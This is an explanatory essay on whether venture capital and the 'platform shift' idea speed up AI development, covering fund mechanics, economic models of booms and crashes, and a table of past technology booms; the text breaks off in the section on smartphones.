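# Platform shifts, venture capital and the pace of AI development

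## What a platform shift is and how venture capital works

A platform shift is the move of new products, investment and company creation from one dominant computing platform to another, as when the personal computer took over from the mainframe, and the smartphone from the personal computer. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many investors and analysts have described generative AI as the next platform shift. They often argue that because money and skilled workers move quickly to a new platform, AI is developing and spreading faster than it otherwise would, and that it would slow down if the money and workers left.

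The claim has four links:

1. A platform shift draws money, because investors expect the largest new companies to grow up on the new platform.
2. Money draws people. Well-funded firms hire engineers and researchers away from other work, and founders start companies where they can raise funds.
3. Money and people speed up frontier development, meaning the research and training that produce the most capable AI models.
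4. Money and people speed up deployment, meaning the work of putting AI into products and into use by people and firms.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Investors might pay higher prices for the same shares. AI laboratories might outbid one another for the same few thousand researchers without adding to their number. The claim about a reversal also does not follow automatically from the claim about a boom. A data centre can keep running after its first owner goes bankrupt, and published research remains available after the firm that paid for it closes, so AI could slow down less when investors leave than it sped up when they arrived.

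### Platforms in the computer industry

In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999), a history covering the 1960s to the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein define a platform as a bundle of standard components around which buyers and sellers coordinate their efforts. The components are interchangeable, so a customer can replace the processor, the disk drive or a program and keep the rest.

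IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, is the classic case. IBM's earlier computer lines could not run one another's programs, so a customer who outgrew a small machine had to rewrite its software for a larger one. The System/360 was a family of machines of different sizes that ran the same programs and worked with the same peripherals. Customers could then move to a bigger processor without rewriting their software.

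On this account, such a platform stays in place because people have made investments in it that they cannot recover. A bank that has written its accounting programs for the System/360 and trained its staff to use it loses most of that investment if it moves to a different system. So does a software company that writes programs for the platform, or a manufacturer that builds disk drives to fit it. Users and suppliers each invest because they expect the other to stay. This feedback leaves room for only a few platforms in any one market, and it lets a platform last after all its original components have been replaced.

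It also makes a direct attack on an established platform very hard. A rival with a better mainframe still had to persuade customers to throw away their programs. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that the successful challengers instead used what they call indirect entry, starting in a segment that the established platform served badly or not at all. Minicomputers went to laboratories and engineers, and personal computers to hobbyists and then to office workers with spreadsheets. There they built up their own software and customers. It took years of growth before networks of small machines could take over work that large companies had kept on mainframes. IBM's profits collapsed in the early 1990s, about a decade after it had launched its own personal computer.

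An investor can be right that a platform will succeed but wrong about the company that appears to own it. The IBM PC, released in 1981, is an example. IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and other manufacturers soon sold compatible computers. The platform grew, but IBM lost control of it, and most of the profit went to Intel and Microsoft.

### The popular version

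People in the technology business also use a looser idea of a platform shift, and the best-known version comes from the analyst Benedict Evans. In *AI eats the world*, a slide presentation he updates twice a year, Evans (2026) says a platform shift happens every 10 to 15 years and lists five platforms: mainframes, PCs, the web, smartphones and generative AI. When the new one arrives, he writes, "all tech innovation, investment and company creation switches over". This statement covers the first link of the claim and much of the second.

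The 10-to-15-year interval between platform shifts is a rule of thumb at best, because there are few cases and much freedom in choosing which to count. With the obvious dates, which are the System/360 in 1964, the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial web in the mid-1990s, the iPhone in 2007 and ChatGPT in 2022, the average gap is between 14 and 15 years. But the list has changed over time. *Selling Tech to Everyone — Changes Everything* (Evans and Sinofsky, 2014), a podcast episode about smartphones, compared them with the mainframe, the minicomputer and the PC. The list now omits the minicomputer and includes the web, which then counted as part of the PC's story.

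Evans's series was also chosen in hindsight, so it includes only shifts that succeeded. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021), a review of the academic research, describes brief venture booms in clean energy from 2004 to 2006 and in blockchain and cryptocurrencies from 2016 to 2018. Neither appears in Evans's series. A rush of money therefore does not prove that a platform shift is under way, and testing the first link only on successful shifts makes it look stronger than it is. The word "all" is also too strong. As Janeway and colleagues note, American venture capital has for forty years gone mainly to two broad fields, information technology and biotechnology, and drug companies did not switch to building for smartphones.

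Evans's account is more compatible with the two economists' than it seems, because he describes where new activity goes while they explain why old activity stays. Founders abandoned the mainframe decades ago, for example, but banks still run programs on it.

There is disagreement over whether AI models are a platform at all. Evans argues that the leading models are close to commodities, very similar for most general uses and without network effects (the gains each user of a product gets from the presence of other users). If a firm can swap one model for another in an afternoon, it has invested little in either and has much less reason to stay than System/360 customers had. The model would then be an exchangeable component, like a disk drive, and the durable platform would form in the software that companies build around models. Money can still flow in quickly under those conditions, but it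 is less certain to stay with the laboratories that train the models.

### One more shift, or something larger

Evans thinks AI is another platform shift, similar in scale to earlier ones. In Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, an interview with the podcaster Shane Parrish, he says AI is "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". He expects new products to form around it for 10 or 15 years, after which it will be just software. He contrasts his view with those of people who think AI is at least comparable to computing as a whole, and others who compare it to electricity or the industrial revolution. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz introduced Evans and Torenberg's *AI Eats the World* (2025), an episode of its own podcast, by asking whether AI is just another platform shift or something closer to electricity or computing in scale.

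Evans acknowledges a gap in his position. With PCs, the web and smartphones, engineers knew the physical limits of what the next year could bring, but nobody knows how much better large language models can get. His *AI eats the world* of November 2025 therefore puts a question mark after generative AI in the series of platform shifts. He adds that a technology "only" as big as mobile or the internet would seem big enough.

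The two views imply different levels of investment. If AI is one more platform shift, most of the money should come from elsewhere in technology, as investors switch from the previous platform's companies to the new one's. Total investment should grow to about the size that the web or the smartphone justified, adjusted for a larger economy, and level off once the technology matures. If AI is closer to electricity, its returns will come from almost every industry, and investment far above the technology industry's usual budget could be sound. The capital spending that Evans reports for 2026 already looks more like the second case. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta plan to spend about $700 billion between them, compared with roughly $300 billion a year for the world's telecoms companies and $1 trillion for oil and gas. These plans reflect the companies' bets, which may turn out to be wrong.

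Janeway and colleagues point out that inventors and firms took several decades to settle on commercially viable uses of electric power, and that an early use of the telephone was to broadcast entertainment into homes. A technology on that scale can greatly benefit society and still ruin its early investors, who need their money back sooner. Comparing AI to such technologies therefore supports investing larger sums, but also waiting longer for returns.

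An investor who cannot tell which view is correct can take a middle position. If building too early means a few years of idle capacity, and building too late means losing the whole business, it makes sense to spend more than the expected market would justify. Evans quotes the chief executives of Alphabet and Meta, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg, making this argument. It holds for a company with large profits to spend, but it is much weaker for one that has to borrow, since a few idle years can bankrupt it.

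Many of the people who use the term have money at stake. A venture firm has to persuade its own backers that an unusual opportunity has opened, and calling it a "platform shift" helps make that case. Evans was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz in 2014, when he argued that smartphones would have a greater impact than the mainframe, the minicomputer or the PC. He now works independently, but the *Presentations* page of his website lists Alphabet and Amazon among the companies for which he has given talks. These ties don't make the idea false, and his present view is less enthusiastic than his former employer's financial interest would suggest. They are a reason to check the idea against funding and employment records, which don't depend on anyone's pitch.

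### How a venture fund works

Venture capital is money that funds invest in young private companies in exchange for shares. Fewer than 0.5% of the firms founded in the US each year receive it, according to Janeway and colleagues, yet venture-backed companies make up nearly half of the firms that list their shares on a US stock exchange.

Most of the money in venture funds comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds. They commit a sum to a fund, and the venture firm that manages it, called the general partner, chooses the companies. The firm typically takes a yearly fee of around 2% and about a fifth of the profits. Funds on today's scale are fairly recent. In 1979 US regulators clarified that pension managers could consider the diversification of a whole portfolio when judging whether an investment was prudent, and pension money began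 to flow into venture funds in the 1980s. A platform shift does not need venture capital, however. Long before these changes, IBM paid for the System/360 out of its own resources, at a cost usually put at about $5 billion.

A typical fund lasts ten years and takes no new investors after it closes. The manager invests in the first few years, then helps the companies grow and looks for an exit, which means selling a company to a larger one or listing its shares on a stock exchange. According to Janeway and colleagues, successful exits come seven to ten years after the investment, when the proceeds go back to the limited partners. This schedule suits a technology that matures within 10 to 15 years, but not one that takes 40.

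Even a ten-year venture fund depends on the stock market, because share prices affect when it can sell its stakes and for how much. When prices are high, companies can list and acquirers pay more, but when prices fall, the fund has to wait, with its closing date approaching. Venture fund returns therefore move closely with stock market returns, so the first link of the claim depends partly on stock market investors.

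The manager does not hand a company all the money it will need. Start-ups raise it in successive rounds, and the investors can stop after each. This is staged financing, and a small invented example shows why it matters. Suppose a company needs $1 million to test its product and another $10 million to expand. The test has a one-in-ten chance of success, and a company that passes it and expands is worth $80 million. An investor who commits the full $11 million at the start can expect $8 million back on average, a loss of $3 million. An investor who pays for the test alone, and for the expansion only if the test succeeds, can expect a gain:

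−1 + 0.1 × (80 − 10) = +6 million dollars

The only change is that the investor can now walk away. Whether the investor goes ahead depends on the price of the test. If the test cost $8 million instead of $1 million, the same calculation would give −8 + 7, a loss of $1 million, and the investor would decline.

A new platform can make it cheaper for a start-up to test its idea. After Amazon began to rent out computing by the hour in 2006, start-ups no longer had to buy servers before they knew whether anyone wanted their product, and Janeway and colleagues report that early-stage investment grew substantially as a result. AI models that can be rented have a similar effect for start-ups that build products on them. But for a company that trains frontier models, the first convincing test may cost hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, the computing power needed for training, experiments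 and serving users. Other things being equal, staged financing therefore favours deployment over frontier development.

Because venture funding comes in stages, a company that has passed every test still fails if investors have withdrawn by the time it needs its next round. Economists call this financing risk, and it is the main way a change in investors' mood could slow down sound work.

A venture fund's returns depend on a few winners. Suppose a hypothetical fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, or $100 million in total, ignoring fees. Twelve companies fail and return nothing, six return their $5 million, and one returns $20 million. Together, these nineteen companies return $50 million, half of what the fund invested. For the limited partners to triple their money, the twentieth company has to return $250 million, fifty times what the fund put into it.

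An investor in that position worries less about failures, which cost $5 million each, than about missing the one company whose return pays for all the others. Companies can grow fiftyfold most easily in a market that hardly exists yet, where no established firm has the customers. Venture funds therefore have a reason to crowd into a new platform early, even when they expect most of their investments there to end up worthless.

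### Venture money, corporate spending and debt

Venture capital is only one source of the money behind AI, and no longer the largest. Janeway and colleagues put the capital that venture firms deployed worldwide at over $250 billion in 2019. The four large companies plan to spend nearly three times that in 2026. Their spending is capital expenditure, or capex, which goes to long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Unlike a venture-backed company, a company that pays for capex out of its profits doesn't need an exit or another funding round. It can keep spending through a fall in the stock market for as long as its other businesses earn enough and its board agrees. It can also stop within a quarter or two, because no limited partner has committed the money for years ahead.

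Unlike a venture investor, a lender earns only interest even if the borrower becomes the next Microsoft, so lenders avoid the gambles that venture funds seek out and prefer to lend against a building with a tenant and a long lease. The borrower owes the payments even if AI earns less than it hoped. Evans observes that the large technology companies can no longer pay for all their capex from the cash their businesses generate, as they used to; by late 2025 they were adding leases and debt. The more of the build-out companies fund with debt, the more they would have to cut back if AI revenue disappointed, even if they would have preferred to wait.

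The categories also overlap. OpenAI has no surplus cash to build with, and Evans describes how it has relied on partners including the chip designer Nvidia, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Some of Nvidia's cash returns to it as payment for chips. Databases of venture deals commonly count a supplier's or cloud company's investment in an AI laboratory as venture funding, although the investor has no ten-year fund to close and may care more about selling chips than about the value of its shares. A rise in recorded "venture capital" can therefore reflect more money from limited partners or from a few large companies.

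At a mid-2026 conference covered in Newcomer's *CVAI London*, Josh Tobin of the AI laboratory Recursive said that his company, which had $650 million in funding, had to travel the world persuading data-centre operators to take its business. He said buyers were reserving chips 6 to 18 months ahead and had to compete even for those reservations. One founder's account is weak evidence, but it fits Evans's observation that Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC could not keep up with orders. While chips are that scarce, extra venture money mostly affects which frontier laboratory gets them. More chips come from other companies' capex, after a lead time (the delay between deciding to fund something and being able to use it) that no start-up controls.

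### Why deployment runs on a different clock

More chips and better models don't remove every bottleneck in deployment. Evans (2026) argues in *AI, tools and transformation* that writing new software has seldom been the hard part. Somebody first has to notice that a task could work differently, and most lawyers or salespeople spend their day thinking about clients, not tools. The best solution is often far from obvious, even to a programmer, and many successful software companies came after half a dozen failed attempts at the same problem. Then the whole organisation has to adopt the tool. A single workflow may involve 500 people in five departments under four regulatory regimes, and changing it can take an 18-month sales process.

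Venture capital can help with some of this by paying for failed attempts and sales staff, but it can do little about a customer's committees. Evans bases his argument on his experience of earlier software, and part of it might not apply to AI that does a task outright, without a new tool. He considers this possibility but thinks organisational change would still be a problem.

Start-ups and their investors took up cloud computing within a few years of 2006, but large companies have moved more slowly. In 2025 they still ran only about 30% of their workloads on public clouds, according to a Goldman Sachs survey of technology chiefs that Evans cites.

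## Economic theory: why money moves quickly to a new technology

Economists have several explanations for why money reaches a new technology long before most of its customers do, and they disagree about what ends the rush. Most of their models concern the first link of the claim, that a platform shift draws money. Models of racing also concern the third link, that money and people speed up frontier development.

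### The value of a cheap test

Economists call an investor's choice between stopping and paying for the next round an option. Suppose an invented company needs $5 million for an experiment that has a 10% chance of success. After a success, another $50 million builds a company worth $200 million. After a failure, the investor stops. If the second round is certain to come, the experiment has an expected value of

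−5 + 0.1 × (200 − 50) = +10 million dollars

Now suppose that the investor can't pay for the second round alone, and that other investors will join in only 30% of the time. Counting everyone's gains together, the expected value becomes

−5 + 0.1 × 0.3 × (200 − 50) = −0.5 million dollars

The technology is as good as before, but the experiment is no longer worth funding. The investor needs a one-in-three chance of a second round to break even. If a new tool then halves the cost of the experiment to $2.5 million, the expected value rises to −2.5 + 4.5 = $2 million, and investors will fund it even in the poor market.

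A new platform can make tests cheaper and, by attracting attention, raise the odds that somebody funds the next round. A small change in either can turn a whole class of start-ups from a loss into a gain at about the same time, so the theory predicts a rush more than a gradual drift.

Cheaper tests also make much larger projects worth starting. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) describe a venture that costs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. It is a losing bet if the investor pays for it all at once, but an experiment that shows whether the true chance is 10% or zero is worth up to $8.9 million. If the cost of the experiment then falls from $8.9 million to $5.5 million, the investor can afford to spend $45 million on the second stage instead of $11 million. Their real-world example is nuclear power, where a test reactor can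 cost up to $4 billion. Supercomputers made it cheaper to simulate the inside of a reactor, and investors became willing to back new designs.

The test has to be informative as well as cheap, because the option is worthless if the odds of success are the same whatever the result.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that the pool of venture money is limited in the short run, because pension funds and endowments often decide how much to put in for reasons that have little to do with the available ideas. When experiments become cheaper in one field, money therefore leaves fields where they are still expensive, however useful those fields are to society. They suggest this may be why biotechnology and green technology were short of capital while mobile apps had plenty. This is a more careful version of Evans's remark that all investment "switches over", and it implies that some of the investment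 in AI may be slowing progress in other fields.

### How fear of a missing round can fulfil itself

The example above assumed a 30% chance of a second round, but it is not obvious why rational investors would ever turn down a company that costs $50 million to build and will be worth $200 million. If someone can be relied on to fund it, the first investor need not worry that the second round won't happen.

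Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) address this objection in an appendix to *Financing Risk and Innovation*. They prove that among rational investors, the fear that the next funding round won't happen is not enough to create financing risk. A start-up short of money can keep offering a larger share of itself until an investor accepts, and one will as long as the project is worth more than it costs. The fear is rational only if it reduces the project's own payoff.

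In their model, the availability of funding affects the price at which a start-up can sell itself. The start-up spends a fixed sum each period, then fails, meets a possible buyer, or needs the same sum again. If it can easily raise more money, a buyer has to pay well, because the start-up can refuse the offer and a competitor might buy it later. If funding is no longer available, a start-up that refuses probably won't survive long enough for a competitor to buy it, so the buyer can pay much less.

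The numbers behind the paper's charts show how large the effect can be. In millions of dollars, let each round cost 100. After each round there is a 50% chance of meeting a buyer, a 20% chance of failure and a 30% chance of needing another round. Investors want a return of 10% per period. A buyer pays 300 when funding is plentiful and 100 when it is not. If everyone expects funding to continue in all conditions, the start-up's value above its cost, N, satisfies

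N = (0.5 × 300 + 0.3 × N) / 1.1 − 100, so N = 50

Suppose instead that everyone expects investors to stop funding whenever the market is cold, and that a hot or cold market has an 80% chance of staying that way for another period. The same start-up is then worth about 23 more than its cost in a hot market and about 35 less in a cold one, so nobody funds it when the market is cold.

For a start-up of middling value, investors' expectations of each other are self-fulfilling. If they expect others to continue funding it, funding it is profitable, so they do. If they expect others to stop, as in a cold market, they would lose money by funding it, so they stop too. Investors always fund a good enough company and never fund a bad enough one, whatever they expect of each other.

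A richer investor does not solve the problem. An investor with enough money for two rounds would face the same expected loss at the second round as anyone else, and would also stop. Since they know this in advance, the extra money doesn't help. The exception is an investor who could keep paying forever. That investor would need the cost of one round divided by the required return, or $50 million for a start-up that needs $5 million per period at a required return of 10%.

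Investors can also commit in advance to fund the next round. This would work if a contract could release them when the project fails but bind them when funding becomes scarce across the market. In practice, a court can rarely tell the two situations apart, and founders with money in the bank tend to keep spending it. Investors who commit early therefore give up the option to stop, which is worth most for new and uncertain projects. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal plant, which investors can safely fund in full at the start, with a refinery for a novel biofuel, which needs pilot tests first and must raise money again after each one.

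The theory therefore predicts that a cold market hurts novel, expensive and early-stage projects most. It also predicts that the few start-ups that still raise money will raise more relative to their spending, because investors want them to last until funding returns. Research spending should be much steadier at large companies that pay for it out of their own profits.

The theory suggests that the AI laboratories most exposed to financing risk are those that need outside money for each new generation of models, but they have some protection that the typical start-up lacks. According to the 2015 paper, financing risk is lower when several established companies would compete to buy a start-up or its technology, because the price holds up in a cold market. Large technology companies already own stakes in frontier laboratories and have strong reasons to want their models.

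The model explains how a loss of confidence spreads and whom it hurts, but not when it starts, because it takes changes in the market as given.

Janeway and colleagues describe one possible trigger that has nothing to do with technology. A pension fund with $100 billion might want 15% of it in venture capital. Suppose a stock market fall then cuts the value of its other investments by 30%. Venture stakes have no daily market price, so they stay in the accounts at close to $15 billion, which is now 20% of what remains. The fund is over its target, so it commits less to new venture funds, even if all its start-ups are doing well. In good times, limited partners also tend to put in more after high returns, although those returns come mostly from investments made many years earlier. These decisions take effect slowly, because venture firms usually take three to five years to call in the money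 they have raised. Money can therefore switch between technologies inside existing funds much faster than the total can grow or shrink.

### Mass entry and shakeout without venture capital

Many start-ups would probably enter a new technology even without venture funds. The economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper, and later Klepper with Elizabeth Graddy, traced 46 new products, including automobiles, television, lasers, penicillin and the insecticide DDT. Janeway and colleagues report a strikingly consistent pattern in which many firms entered these markets and most later left. The products reached the market well before a formal venture capital industry existed.

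The usual explanation for the shakeout is the theory of the product life cycle. When a product is new, firms don't know which version customers will want, and often the customers don't either. Many firms enter with different versions, and eventually most buyers settle on one, which economists call the dominant design. Firms that make something else then have to switch or close. Another explanation is a later model by Klepper, in which a large firm can spread the cost of research over more units than a small one, so it keeps cutting its costs until the small firms can't compete.

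None of these models gives investors an active role. In them, the number of firms rises and falls regardless of who provides the money. The timing of a boom is therefore weaker evidence of its cause. If venture money and new AI companies arrive together, the money may be causing the companies to enter the market or merely following them.

In this kind of shakeout, firms close because it has become clear which design works, not because people have lost confidence in the technology. The technology can therefore keep spreading while most of its early makers disappear. A similar shakeout in AI would put many founders out of business without slowing deployment much. It could even speed deployment, since customers who had been waiting to see which product would last could then buy it.

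The theory fits AI applications better than frontier models. Hundreds of companies can each try a different way to use AI in a law firm, but few can afford to train a frontier model, so mass entry is less likely in the frontier model market.

### A rational boom and fall in share prices

Share prices can also rise steeply for a new technology without anyone making a mistake, partly because uncertainty about growth raises a company's value. Suppose a company's profits will grow for ten years by either 0% or 20% a year, with equal odds. Each dollar of profit becomes either $1 or $6.19, an average of about $3.60. If the company were certain to grow at 10% a year, each dollar would become only $2.59. Most new technologies have very uncertain prospects, so shares in their companies can trade at high prices even while the companies earn little.

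Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which the stock prices of firms using a new technology rise and then fall for rational reasons. At first, nobody knows whether the technology is more productive than the old one. A small group of firms, called the new economy, starts using it, and everyone else watches their results. If the results are good enough, the whole economy adopts the technology and cannot return to the old one.

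Good results raise the profits that investors expect from the new firms, which pushes up their share prices. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, which changes the kind of risk shareholders carry. While the technology is small, its failure would hurt only the firms that use it, and an investor can offset the loss by owning many other shares. Once everyone depends on it, a disappointment would hurt nearly everything the investor owns. Investors want a higher return for carrying a risk they can't spread, so they pay less for the shares.

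In the model's price formula, uncertainty about the technology enters the logarithm of the ratio of market value to book value as

½A²σ² if the economy rejects the technology, and ½A²(1 − 2γ)σ² if it adopts it

Here σ² is the uncertainty, A grows with the time remaining, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. With γ = 4, the value in the paper's main simulations, the factor (1 − 2γ) equals −7. Uncertainty that used to raise the price now lowers it, by seven times as much on the logarithmic scale.

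Prices climb at first because the higher expected profits outweigh the higher risk, then drop when the risk becomes the stronger effect. In the simulations, a new technology starts with about a 2% chance of adoption. In cases where it is adopted, the new firms' market-to-book ratio takes five years on average to fall from its peak to its lowest point, but in 5% of those cases it takes less than 1.7 years.

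Investors in the model never expect a fall. Most technologies stay small, and on average shareholders earn a fair return. The boom and bust appear only in hindsight, among the technologies that succeeded. Prices fall because the technology is about to be used everywhere. This matters for the claim about a reversal, because it implies that a crash in AI shares would coincide with faster deployment.

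*This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), an opinion article in Advisor Perspectives, applied this work to AI. It argued that the valuation ratios of AI-linked shares, such as price to earnings, will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer.

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) dispute the mechanism. They reran the original code and found that, in the model's main version, prices fall only if the economy has a single chance to adopt the technology, on a date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outlook from "never" to "now", and the risk jumps. If the economy can adopt at any time, the same news only brings the expected date somewhat closer. The risk then grows in small steps and higher expected profits always outweigh it, so share prices rise until adoption. Pástor and Veronesi had also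 solved this more realistic version, but they reported market-to-book ratios rather than prices. The ratios do fall, because book value grows quickly and investors expect unusually high productivity to return to normal.

Gutierrez and Ready got this result with all 16 combinations of assumptions in their main comparison, though they could produce a fall with values they consider implausible. This criticism only partly undermines the opinion article's forecast, which was about valuation ratios. AI companies could become cheaper relative to their earnings while their share prices keep rising.

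They also looked for the mechanism in market data. If it were at work, prices should fall while profits are still improving. When dot-com share prices collapsed, the companies' profitability was also falling sharply. For companies held by five AI-focused funds, prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. The dot-com result is more convincing because nobody can measure how close the economy is to full adoption of AI, so a defender of the original model could say that the turning point had not yet come. Even so, rational repricing now looks like a weak explanation for a large fall in prices.

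### Installation and deployment

Carlota Perez, who studies how finance and technology interact, places the crash between two periods of a technological revolution, each lasting decades. During the first, the installation period, new industries and infrastructure push into the old economy. The revolution starts as "a small fact and a big promise", in her words as quoted by the newsletter Stratechery, and the period ends in a frenzy of speculation. After the crash comes the deployment period, when the technology becomes normal practice and reshapes the rest of the economy.

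*Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (Perez, 2012) describes the crash as the swing from capitalism led by finance to capitalism guided by production. Speculators pay for networks before there are enough customers to justify them. When the speculators lose their money, the networks remain, and other businesses can use them cheaply. In this account, a boom speeds up the building of infrastructure, though the recession after it still causes delay. As the title suggests, Perez thinks governments have a part in bringing about the better years after the recession.

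In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024), Perez treats AI as a key development within the revolution in information and communications technology that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, so she doesn't see the AI boom as the frenzy of a new revolution. If the existing revolution has already had its crash, her sequence gives no reason to expect a second crash for AI.

However, dating the turning point is a problem. Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, argues that the internet crash and the credit crisis later in the 2000s were two parts of a single event, equivalent to the crash of 1929. In 2012 she still placed the world at the turning point. A scheme that can stretch one turning point over a decade is hard to refute and offers little help in interpreting a particular fall in AI shares. It is more useful for asking what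 survives a crash, which historians can check case by case.

### Speculation

Many economists think investors in a new technology pay too much. Charles Kindleberger and Robert Shiller described how rising prices attract people who buy because they expect prices to keep rising. Professional fund managers may also buy shares they consider too expensive, because they could lose clients if they alone miss a boom, but have an excuse if they lose money along with everyone else.

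Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch studied 58 technologies over 150 years to find out why some produced speculative bubbles and others did not. According to Janeway and colleagues, Goldfarb and Kirsch concluded that a bubble requires uncertainty about a technology's commercial future, ordinary investors who can buy in, and a story that leads people to the same belief about the future. The idea of a platform shift is such a story, and it is easy to repeat.

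A speculative boom can end without any bad news about the technology, because buyers run out or insiders start to sell. Shareholders who own stock before a company lists often have to wait several months after the listing to sell it. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson linked the end of the dot-com boom to these restrictions expiring. Venture funds handed out less than $4 billion in shares and cash in the third quarter of 1999, and more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2000.

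Speculation can fund real progress when investors overpay for shares in a company that then spends their money on useful research. How much a crash slows the technology depends on what the company would have done if its shares had been sensibly priced, and that can't be inferred from the share price.

### Why a crash does not identify its cause

Each of these explanations allows for many new companies, rising prices and a sudden fall, so we can't choose between them from prices alone. They differ in what else should happen around the time of the fall, and in what the fall would mean for AI.

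| Explanation | Other evidence that would support it | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Financing risk | Sound start-ups can't raise money, while companies with their own cash carry on | Novel projects stop, and large companies keep building |
| Product life cycle | Products become more alike before firms start to close | Fewer companies, but continued deployment |
| Rational repricing | Prices fall while profits are still improving | Deployment speeds up |
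| Installation and deployment | Other firms take over the infrastructure and find new uses for it | A delay, then wider deployment |
| Speculation | Prices had risen far beyond any plausible forecast of profits | A slowdown wherever spending depended on those prices |

The number of failures doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose that in a normal year 5 of a fund's 10 companies fail and the other 5 each return twice their cost. In a boom year, 8 fail. If the other 2 still return only twice their cost, the fund has chosen worse companies. If they return ten times their cost, it has chosen riskier ones and done better overall. It takes years to tell which, because the big successes need time to grow. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that low financing risk encourages the riskier choice, and their *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013) found this pattern among American start-ups.

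The explanations can also be true at the same time. A shakeout among AI applications could frighten investors, who then refuse to fund a sound laboratory because they expect other investors to refuse. The shakeout itself would do little harm to progress, but the laboratory's loss of funding could do a lot.

### Racing for a lead

Companies may also hurry because the first to succeed will win most of the customers. Economists model this as a race in which each competitor pays for a chance to win. Whether the race speeds up progress depends largely on how different the competitors' attempts are.

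Suppose a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year has a 20% chance each year of making a certain breakthrough. Alone, it needs five years on average and spends $5 billion. With five such laboratories trying independent approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

The average wait falls to about 1.5 years, and the five together spend about $7.4 billion. Society gets the breakthrough three and a half years sooner for an extra $2.4 billion, and the earlier arrival could be worth far more than that.

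But if all five follow the same approach, they succeed or fail together, so the average wait is still five years and the total cost is $25 billion. Real laboratories are somewhere in between. Frontier laboratories train broadly similar models on similar chips, so their attempts are probably far from independent, although their data, training methods and products differ.

A race can also attract too many competitors. If a sixth laboratory joins the five independent ones, the average wait falls by only about seven weeks, but the newcomer has a one-in-six chance of winning. If the prize is worth $60 billion, that chance is worth $10 billion, against expected spending of about $1.4 billion. The laboratory therefore has a strong incentive to enter, even though most of its expected gain would otherwise have gone to the other five.

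Scarce inputs make duplication worse. In the example, a sixth laboratory can hire its own researchers and buy its own chips. When chips are scarce, it can only take them from the other laboratories, and the total amount of work may fall if the best experiments need more compute than any one laboratory can now get. But higher chip prices encourage manufacturers to expand, so the race can waste money in the short run and still speed up progress a few years later.

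Firms race hardest when they are close together and the winner gains a lasting advantage. A firm that falls far behind may give up, and the leader can then reduce its effort. If competitors can copy a breakthrough within months, a firm does better to let someone else find it first. Evans's view that the leading models are close to commodities would suggest that firms have little incentive to race. But an established company may still spend heavily to protect its existing business, even if it expects little new profit from being first.

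The effect of a reversal depends on the same conditions. If one laboratory runs out of money while chips are scarce, its rivals can take over its chips and staff, so progress slows less than the fall in spending suggests. But if its rivals were spending mainly to keep up with it, they may cut back too.

Investors also influence how many approaches are tried. Janeway and colleagues describe a model by Shai Bernstein and co-authors in which a few large investors control most of the money for mature start-ups. These investors have few partners to oversee their investments, so they make bigger deals rather than more of them. Early investors then crowd into the start-ups most likely to receive that money, since a rival without it would struggle to compete. Funding for experiments can fall even as total funding rises, because money that could have paid for five different approaches goes to one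 or two.

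## Historical comparison: which technology booms lasted

Past booms show whether crashes stopped a technology, delayed it or hardly affected it. They also test the first link of the claim, that a platform shift draws money. They are relevant to frontier development and deployment too, because historians can check whether engineers kept improving a technology, and customers kept buying it, after investors left.

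People often confuse three outcomes of technology booms. Some technologies, such as smartphones, last without ever having a crash. Others, such as personal computers and the internet, last despite a crash that ruins most of their investors, so a crash is poor evidence that a technology has failed. Still others never become a general platform that firms in many industries build on, although they may survive in a smaller role.

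The table shows the money before, at and after each peak. The personal computer figures come from *U.S. venture capital disbursements, by industry category* in the 2004 edition of Science and Engineering Indicators, a US government compilation. The internet figures and the first clean energy figure come from *U.S. venture capital investment, by industry and Internet-related* in the 2008 edition. The smartphone figures come from Janeway and colleagues. The later clean energy figures and the cryptocurrency figures are rounded industry estimates, which differ between databases. No good series exists for expert systems, an early form of AI, so the table uses the sales of Symbolics, then the largest specialist AI company. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

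| Boom | Measure | Before | Peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | US venture investment in computer hardware | $0.13 billion (1980) | $1.08 billion (1983) | $0.29 billion (1990) |
| Expert systems | Symbolics's product sales | None (1980) | $102 million (1986) | $56 million (1988) |
| Internet | US venture investment in internet-related companies | $0.7 billion (1994) | $79.4 billion (2000) | $8.6 billion (2003) |
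| Clean energy | US venture investment in energy start-ups (2004 includes other industrial firms) | $0.76 billion (2004) | Roughly $4–5 billion (2008) | Roughly $2 billion (2013) |
| Smartphones | Venture investment worldwide, all fields | Under $40 billion (2009) | Over $250 billion (2019) | No crash by 2019 |
| Cryptocurrency, first boom | Sales of new digital tokens | Under $0.3 billion (2016) | $7 billion or more (2018) | Down by over 80% (2019) |
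| Cryptocurrency, second boom | Venture investment in crypto companies | About $3 billion (2020) | $25–33 billion (2021) | About $10 billion (2023) |

### Smartphones lasted without a crash

Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and opened its App Store a year later. Most app companies' potential customers had already bought a phone and a data plan, so a start-up with a few programmers could reach millions of people. Investment in app companies was spread over about ten years, whereas most PC and internet investment came within three.

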